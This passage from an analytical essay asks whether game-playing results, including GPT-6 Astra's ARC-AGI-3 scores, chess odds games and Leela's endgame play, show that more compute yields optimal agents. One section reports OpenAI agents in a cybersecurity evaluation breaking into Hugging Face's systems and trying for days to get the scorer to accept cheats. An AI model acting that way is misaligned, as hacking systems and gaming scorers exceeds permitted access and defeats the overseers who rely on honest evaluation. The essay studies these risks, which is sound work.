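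Ten members of the public try each game. The human number for each level, h, is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of finishers is even. People who failed don't count, so on hard levels the baseline comes from the more successful players. The foundation also estimates an "optimal playthrough", the fewest actions a player would need if they already understood the game, but doesn't use it in the score, so a system can score 100% without coming close to that minimum.

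### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another, on the same 55 games.

The two set-ups, or harnesses, differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and a feature designed by OpenAI condenses long conversations. The table gives Astra's score and the cost of the run at each reasoning setting.

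| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning effort generally helped Astra with the Standard harness, although it did better with none than with a little, and effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points, and cost slightly less. Keeping what it had already worked out helped the model more than extra thinking before each move.

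The 62.7% is the score to compare with those of other companies' models, because they are tested with the same harness. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much Sol gained from keeping its reasoning and condensing its history.

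With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is impressive, but it also shows that the baseline is far from optimal, so a score near 100% doesn't show whether a model is near the optimum. ARC Prize compared Astra with the human baseline, not with the optimal playthroughs. Comparing it with the optimal playthroughs would come closer to measuring an optimality gap, although some of the extra actions would be unavoidable exploration.

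Astra did well partly by turning unknown rules into known ones. Its notes listed objects, coordinates and rules in a compact shorthand it invented. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote search programs for a maze with moving patrols and checked their predictions against what happened. ARC Prize noticed that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they do. Once a model understands the rules, the problem is much like chess, and more search can help.

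Later results are harder to compare. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of the foundation's public competition. Programs there must run without internet access and finish within nine hours, so they can't use a model like Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the model's results only for other tests.

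All the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and have definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Success in them doesn't guarantee success in other unfamiliar settings. GPT-6 Astra needed half as many actions as people in these games. But on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 29.8%, compared with 64.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The two tests use different scales, so these results don't measure how much harder it is to control the robot.

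### Weather and missing measurements

Weather forecasters know the main rules, the laws of physics, but they can't measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly. Small measurement errors grow until the forecast is no better than the average for the time of year.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that even tiny measurement errors limit detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks. He reasoned that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added five days and each later halving added half as much as the last, all of them together could never add more than ten days. If all errors instead doubled every two days, each halving would add two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would then add about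 20 days, and there would be no final limit.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that figure. The researchers re-forecast past weather with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecasts more accurate and obtained useful ones for at least 33 days. The same adjusted conditions also improved forecasts from another model, Pangu-Weather, but by less, so some of the gain probably came from cancelling out GraphCast's own errors.

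The result shows that some starting conditions lead to accurate forecasts for more than a month, but a forecaster still has to find them without knowing how the weather will turn out. Two weeks remains the conventional estimate of the practical limit, and the limit in principle is less certain than it used to seem.

Without perfect measurements, no amount of compute can produce the weather forecast that someone who had them could make. More compute can bring forecasters closer to the best forecast that the existing measurements allow, which fits the steady improvement that Thompson, Ge and Manso found as computing power grew. But for a day several weeks ahead, that best forecast may be barely better than the seasonal average.

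In the extreme case of a coin toss, the best possible prediction is right half the time, and anyone can match it, whereas the optimum in chess is high and hard to reach. Poor results in an open environment therefore don't show that a system has a large optimality gap. It may already be doing about as well as its information allows, in which case faster computers would help little, but better measurements could help a lot.

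### When the scorer is part of the environment

No legal chess move changes how the players record the result. An AI agent working on real computers may be able to change how its work is scored, because the scoring program also runs on a computer.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they apparently did so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents spent several days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so their account of the motive may be incomplete.

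The agents were acting on the test as well as the task, which the test's designers had not intended. In such an environment, the highest-scoring behaviour may not be the behaviour the designers want. More compute could then bring agents closer to the highest score without bringing them closer to the intended behaviour, and could even move them further from it.

Test designers can reduce the problem when they know what kind of shortcut to expect. The ARC Prize Foundation limits the credit for any one level partly because an AI system might find a two-action exploit in a level that takes people 20 actions. The limit keeps one such level from inflating the average score. It wouldn't help against an agent that could change the scoring program. A designer also can't write a rule for every shortcut without knowing everything the agent can do.

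### Small and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage drew a more general distinction in 1954. In a small world, a person can list every relevant state, every available action and the consequence of each action in each state, and can then choose a complete plan in advance, following the proverb "look before you leap". In what later writers call a large world, they can't make this list and have to deal with some things as they arise.

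Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two possible states of the egg and three actions, the problem fits in a table of six consequences. The table is this small only because it leaves things out, such as whether a guest is allergic to eggs.

One objection is that the distinction combines two obstacles. Savage thought that planning a whole game of chess in advance was far beyond human power. But chess has a finite number of states, and it is so hard because of the amount of calculation required. More computing power helps with that obstacle, as it did in checkers, but it helps much less when nobody knows what the possible states are.

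Adding "something else happens" formally completes the list, but a decision-maker also needs to know what each action would lead to in that case. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has a more ambitious proposal, in which the agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives simpler programs more weight. In theory this covers every world that a program can describe. But no real computer can carry out the full calculation, and the agent's early choices depend on how it assigns the weights.

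Savage also had no general rule for deciding when a small world is a good enough model of the large one, and thought it was a matter of judgement and experience. This seems the most serious difficulty for the argument from games. More compute will help a program find the best plan in a simplified model, but the plan may still be poor if the model omits something important.

### Unknown rules, changing rules and missing possibilities

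Unlike a board game, an environment can have rules that are unknown or that change, and some possibilities may be missing from the player's list. The game with nine buttons shows why these are different problems. Suppose the player goes through many levels, one after another.

| Situation | Average presses per level | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The player knows the right button | 1 | nothing |
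| The right button is unknown but stays the same | 5 on the first level, then 1 | experience |
| The right button moves before one level in ten | 1.45 after the first level | signs that it has moved, or where to |
| The right action is not to press a button | no meaningful average | thinking of a new action |

When the rules are unknown but fixed, learning them takes extra effort only at first. Over a thousand levels, the average number of presses per level falls to almost one.

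When the rules keep changing, the player keeps needing extra presses. Suppose that 10% of the time the button moves to one of the other eight positions at random. The player then tries the old position first and needs 4.5 more presses on average to find the new one. The long-run average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.45 presses. No player can do better without further information, so a player who achieves this average has no optimality gap, even though a player who could see the changes would need fewer presses.

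It also matters whether anyone announces the change. FIDE published its changes to the fifty-move rule, so programmers could work out which won endings had become draws. Go solvers reran their calculation to find how superko changes the value of the 4 × 7 board. Compute is enough to handle an announced change, but if the change is unannounced, the player first needs evidence of it, and old experience may be misleading until then.

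Other players can change the problem a program faces without warning, even when the rules stay the same. The researchers who defended KataGo, a Go program, against one attack had, in effect, a solution for the opponents they knew about, but newly trained opponents still beat it.

Faster search won't find the right action if it isn't among the options being searched. Extra compute might help a system generate new options, but solved games don't show how quickly it would do so, because their rules supply every possible move.

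### The big world hypothesis

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis" that in many decision problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. Such an agent can neither perceive the world's full state nor store the best action for every state, so it has to rely on approximations, even after learning for a long time. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that an agent too small to hold a model of the whole world must therefore keep deciding what to remember and what to forget.

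Agents and the computers they run on are growing quickly, but Javed and Sutton argue that computing power makes the agent's problem bigger too. Better sensors produce more detailed data, and the world contains other computers and agents, whose behaviour becomes more complex as they improve. This argument is plausible for markets and cybersecurity, where an agent's opponents also get faster machines. It is less convincing for predicting how a protein folds, because proteins do not become more complicated when computers improve.

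*The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 follow-up, treats the agent as computationally embedded in its world. The agent has to model the world with only part of the world's resources, so a complete model is impossible in most cases, though the agent may not need one.

Games provide good evidence for this second objection. A player can win the take-away game with a million counters by remembering one fact about multiples of three. In Hex, Jones found that the compute needed for near-perfect play grew far more slowly than the number of arrangements. A small agent can act well in a big world if the world has regularities that it can learn. Whether open environments have enough of them is an empirical question. Hex is more likely to have them because its rules are simple and fixed.

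*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as AI models grow, their internal descriptions of the world become more alike because they are all approaching the same underlying reality. If so, an agent trained in a rich enough simulation might act well in the real world without further training. But models could also become alike because they learn from similar data, and they could agree on common situations while all missing the same rare ones.

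To help decide between the two views, researchers could compare agents of increasing size, some that keep learning after training and some that don't, in an environment that doesn't reset. If the big world hypothesis is right, continued learning should remain valuable however large the agents become. If large models are converging on a nearly complete description of the world, the advantage of continued learning should shrink as the agents grow, at least while the world's rules stay the same.

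## What the record implies for maximising and satisficing

Herbert Simon used chess to explain why people settle for choices that are good enough. Chess players can see every piece and know all the rules, but finding the best move usually takes far more calculation than they can do. According to Science News, people in his model rely on rules of thumb learned from experience.

Gobet (2016), in *From Bounded Rationality to Expertise*, gives two reasons why Simon rejected the idea of perfectly rational decision-makers. The world is too complex for anyone to have all the relevant information, and human attention and learning are limited. Chess players have all the information, so chess programs can test only the part of Simon's case that concerns limits on thinking.

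### Have chess programs proved Simon wrong?

The Information Philosopher's *Herbert Simon* reports that Simon predicted in the mid-1950s that computers would surpass people at chess within a decade, though it took about four. The computers' victories therefore don't count against his theory. To refute it, a program would have to find the best move by complete calculation, and in chess only tablebases do that. In all other positions, Stockfish relies on estimates and stops searching long before the end of the game, as a human player does, though it searches much further.

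Stockfish does differ from Simon's decision-makers in what makes it stop searching. *Bounded Rationality*, a short account of Simon's 1955 article, gives the example of a shopper who finds a jam that meets her standards and buys it every month without trying the others. A chess program in a tournament usually searches until it has used the time allotted for the move, then plays the move it rates highest, with no standard for what counts as "good enough".

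### What cheaper search would change

Cheaper compute affects these two kinds of agent differently. Suppose an agent examines options one at a time, and the quality of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent could decide when to stop in several ways:

- With a fixed standard, it takes the first option of at least 0.9.
- With a fixed budget, it examines as many options as it can afford and takes the best.
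- If it weighs costs, it continues only while another look is worth the price. When it already has an option of quality t, one more look improves on it by (1 − t)²/2 on average. If a look costs c, the agent should stop at any option above 1 − √(2c).

The table shows what happens when each look takes a quarter of the resources it did before. The budget starts at ten looks, and the cost-weighing agent starts with c = 0.005.

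| How the agent stops | Average quality before | Average quality after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fixed budget | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Weighs costs | 0.95 | 0.975 |

The agent with a fixed standard makes the same choices and pays less for them. The other two move closer to the best possible choice. Cheaper compute would therefore turn satisficers into something like maximisers only if they settle for a good enough choice because searching is expensive. We can't tell from games how common such agents will be, because programmers design game programs to use the time they are given.

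The example also assumes that the agent sees the true quality of each option. If it sees only estimates, a longer search gives it more chances to find an option it has overrated, as happened when KataGo settled on losing moves.

The published argument closest to the claim that cheaper compute will remove these limits is about learning. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They pointed out that AlphaZero learned chess in hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The reply argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay probably comes from how much data AI systems need. The AI Futures Project expects these systems to need less data as they gain compute and better algorithms and begin to improve themselves.

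GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give this view some support, since Astra learned most levels in fewer actions than people did. But its score also depended heavily on what the test set-up let it remember, so compute was only part of the explanation. The Elo gains per doubling in chess or Hex measure something else, so they can't be used to project how quickly systems will learn from less data.

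### Limits outside the calculation

The record supports the first two premises of the argument from games better than it supports the third, which is that open environments resemble games in the respects that matter.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, so the systems can't remove them by improving their own design. For example, testing a drug or an economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies are unlikely to let AI developers expand freely.

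Mind Matters (2020) presents a related argument from the writer George Gilder, that in games "the map is the territory". Checkers consists only of the pieces, the board and the rules, so a program that has these has a complete description of the game. This is a fair objection to the third premise, but it does not show how well a program can do with an imperfect map. More computing power has helped weather forecasters, even though their map is imperfect.

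Pinball shows how severe a limit on information can be. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of

5^12 ≈ 244 million,

which is enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. To predict one more bounce, a player would have to measure the starting position five times as precisely. A faster computer with the same measurements wouldn't help.

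A pinball player can still do well by hitting the ball again before the uncertainty grows too large. Limits on prediction restrict control less when an agent can observe the results and correct its course. Similarly, under the big world hypothesis, an agent is too small to represent its whole environment, but it may be able to act well on a small part of that environment.

### How much room is there above human skill?

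An AI system could be far from optimal and still far better than people, and its lead over people matters more if the concern is how AI compares with us. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes this case using chess. Stockfish doesn't understand every position better than every human, but its rating of 3700 is over 800 points above the human record. By the Elo formula, that gives it odds of about 100 to one against Magnus Carlsen at his best. The post argues that AI could likewise defeat people in a struggle over the future without being better at everything.

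How large the margin can become depends on the task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limits on human ability: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He and Kapoor argue that most tasks aren't like chess, and they think people already perform many tasks about as well as is possible given the role of chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

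Forecasting shows what this claim means. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

where lower is better. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A better forecaster can remove the 0.01, but the 0.21 is irreducible error.

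However, an error is irreducible only relative to what the forecaster knows. Suppose two thirds of these events actually have a 95% chance of happening and the rest have a 20% chance, which averages 70%. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart can reduce the score from 0.21 to about 0.085. Forecasters who can't tell them apart can't get below 0.21 and might mistake this for the limit.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar reply. It accepts that some error is irreducible and that forecasting may have little room left to improve, but sees no reason for the limit to fall at the human level. Philip Tetlock's research found "superforecasters" who beat the previous best, and later methods of combining forecasts beat individual superforecasters. At each stage, someone could have mistaken the current record for the limit. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* mocks the same mistake through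 a chess player who believes he belongs to a top tier that no simple number can describe.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, adds the example of protein structure prediction, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% until DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good example of a plateau that wasn't a limit, but the task is more like a game than election forecasting is, because the laws of physics don't change and experiments can confirm the answer.

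The reply's claim that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing is also premature for forecasting. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which finds that language models have passed the median member of the public, are about 20% behind superforecasters, and could match them by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't contradict a prediction that AI will gain no meaningful lead over trained people. On persuasion, GPT-4 beat people in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to them. That counts against the idea that people are near the limit of persuasion, although winning a debate is easier than getting someone to act against their own interests.

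### Tic-tac-toe and larger games

Another argument about how far an agent could surpass human skill starts from tic-tac-toe. Anyone who knows the game can draw against any opponent, however intelligent, because there are so few possible moves. Chess has many more, so skill matters more, but perhaps every player beyond some level could draw against a perfect one. The world outside games allows far more actions, so on this argument a more intelligent agent should have a much larger advantage there.

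The conclusion depends on how much a more skilled player's choices would change the result, not on size alone. Guessing a thousand coin tosses in a row, for example, has 2^1000 possible outcomes but leaves no room for skill. Second Thoughts places chess between two extremes on this scale. Chess suits human judgement to some extent, but it is orderly enough for trillions of precise calculations to be useful.

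Some people think that even a small advantage in intelligence would be decisive in the real world, while others reply that actions there have uncertain effects that add up gradually. Both could be right in different settings. A side that wins each of a series of independent contests with probability 0.51 has about a 54% chance of winning more than half of 100 contests, with an 8% chance of a tie, and about a 98% chance of winning more than half of 10,000. A small advantage becomes decisive when many contests count about equally, but it matters much less when one or two decide the outcome.

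### Games at material odds

When chess players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can start with fewer pieces. These "odds games" show how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal uses games against Stockfish to argue against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI could find a way to overcome any disadvantage. Titotal is rated about 1100 and would expect to beat Stockfish in about one in 1.3 million games on even terms. In one series at odds, titotal took about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to win. Stockfish couldn't reliably win without its queen.

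*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by arithmetic. It estimates that AlphaZero's rating is about 3500 and that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. Losing its queen should lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should easily beat it.

Programs designed to play at odds have done better than this arithmetic suggests. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports that LeelaKnightOdds, a version of Leela adapted to play without one knight, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 14–2 in online blitz. That score corresponds to a lead of about 340 Elo points over Nakamura's rating of about 2800, which puts the program's performance at about 3140. A knight is worth about three pawns, so the arithmetic would put AlphaZero without one at only 2900. But sixteen games are a small sample, and fast games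 favour the machine.

Longer games are a stricter test. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match in which 19 strong players faced odds versions of Leela, mostly with the program starting a rook down. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. They played at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. The project concludes that even a master can no longer count on beating a superhuman program that starts without a rook.

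Stockfish does worse than the odds programs when giving odds because it assumes its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it evaluates almost every move as losing, so it has little basis for choosing the one most likely to confuse a person. The odds programs account for the mistakes that strong human players make. A commenter on titotal's post, rated around 2100 on Lichess, beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first try but reports being crushed by LeelaQueenOdds, which starts without its queen.

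Perfect play would help even less. In a lost position, every legal move loses against a perfect opponent, so a perfect player could choose any of them. Beating people from a bad position depends on knowing how people go wrong. A program's margin over humans and its distance from perfect play can therefore change independently, and it could increase its margin without playing any closer to perfectly.

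The same may be true in Go. One player reports that KataGo can give the best human players three or four stones and still play them evenly, if it takes into account that its opponent is much weaker. If so, the traditional guess that a perfect player could give two to four stones may be too low.

Critics of titotal's argument say that we can learn almost nothing about a conflict between people and AI from the number of pieces Stockfish can give up. They seem right about the exact number, since money, weapons and allies have no agreed value in pawns. The later programs also show that one program's failure to overcome a handicap is weak evidence that none can. But the experiments support titotal's more modest claim that being much better at a task doesn't guarantee victory from every starting point.

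### Why Leela gave away its pieces

The argument from games also depends on the assumptions that any program that plays almost perfectly is a maximiser and that anyone watching would recognise it as one. Leela's early use of tablebases shows why these assumptions can be wrong.

In 2018, version 0.17.0 of Leela could look up whether an endgame was won, drawn or lost, but only immediately after a capture or pawn move. It could not look up how far away the win was. Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* explains that, with seven pieces left and an estimated 99% chance of winning, Leela might give away material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, because it counted that as a 100% chance. It then had to play the ending without further help, and sometimes it drew or lost games that would have gone better without the tablebase.

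The tablebase was correct, but as revoof explains, programs also need the distance tables to finish complicated endings reliably.

Maximising caused this mistake. A satisficer that accepted a 99% chance of winning could have kept its extra pieces. Leela gave them up to raise its chance from 99% to 100%, but the 100% assumed perfect play afterwards. If Leela could win the simplified ending only 80% of the time, its chance of winning fell from 99% to 80%.

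Some of these games ended in draws or losses, so they don't show perfect play that merely looked careless. *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, by the chess programmer Brausch, describes a better example of such play. Brausch found that Leela 0.24.1 outplayed Stockfish 11 in the middlegame but sacrificed pieces for nothing in won endings. When the fifty-move rule was about to make the game a draw, Leela started to play well and won.

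Those sacrifices did not change the result, though they were probably poor by a finer measure, such as the number of moves to checkmate. KataGo plays for any win rather than the largest one for the same reason. Another contributor to *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* suggested that Leela choose at random among moves with equal winning chances. Leela would then be less predictable but would still waste pieces. To play as people expect, it would need a second measure to break ties, such as how soon it can win.

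### What good play shows about an agent's goals

If several moves are certain to win, a maximiser that values only the result has no reason to prefer one over another. A satisficer content with any win would accept the same moves, so an observer couldn't tell from their play which was which. An observer who expected fast wins might think neither was playing well.

A maximiser and a satisficer differ when the result is still uncertain. If one move has a 99% chance of winning and another has a 99.9% chance, the maximiser always takes the second, while a satisficer with a 95% standard might take either. Researchers who want to know which kind of agent they have should look at what it gives up for small improvements, because both kinds can have a high success rate.

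Chess programs also have a goal with an upper limit, since nothing counts for more than a win. A goal such as profit has no maximum, so options would seldom tie, and an agent trying to maximise it would usually have some reason to keep searching. None of the solved games has an unlimited goal. Even where players count points, the total can't exceed 48 stones in awari or 361 points on a full Go board. The record from games therefore can't show whether training would produce a system that pursues an unlimited goal, or how such a system would behave.

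However, an upper limit on the goal doesn't necessarily make an agent restrained. Leela's goal had one, but Leela still sacrificed material to gain the last percentage point in its chance of winning, because its pieces had value only as a means of winning. An agent that is nearly certain of success can still sacrifice more to become slightly more certain. In chess it can sacrifice only its own pieces, but in an open environment it could use up things that people value and its goal omits.

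Researchers could study part of this question in Go. They could train some programs only to win and others to win by as many points as possible, then give both the same choices between a safer win and a larger one. The experiment would show how a higher ceiling affects the risks a program takes, but it would not test a goal without a ceiling.
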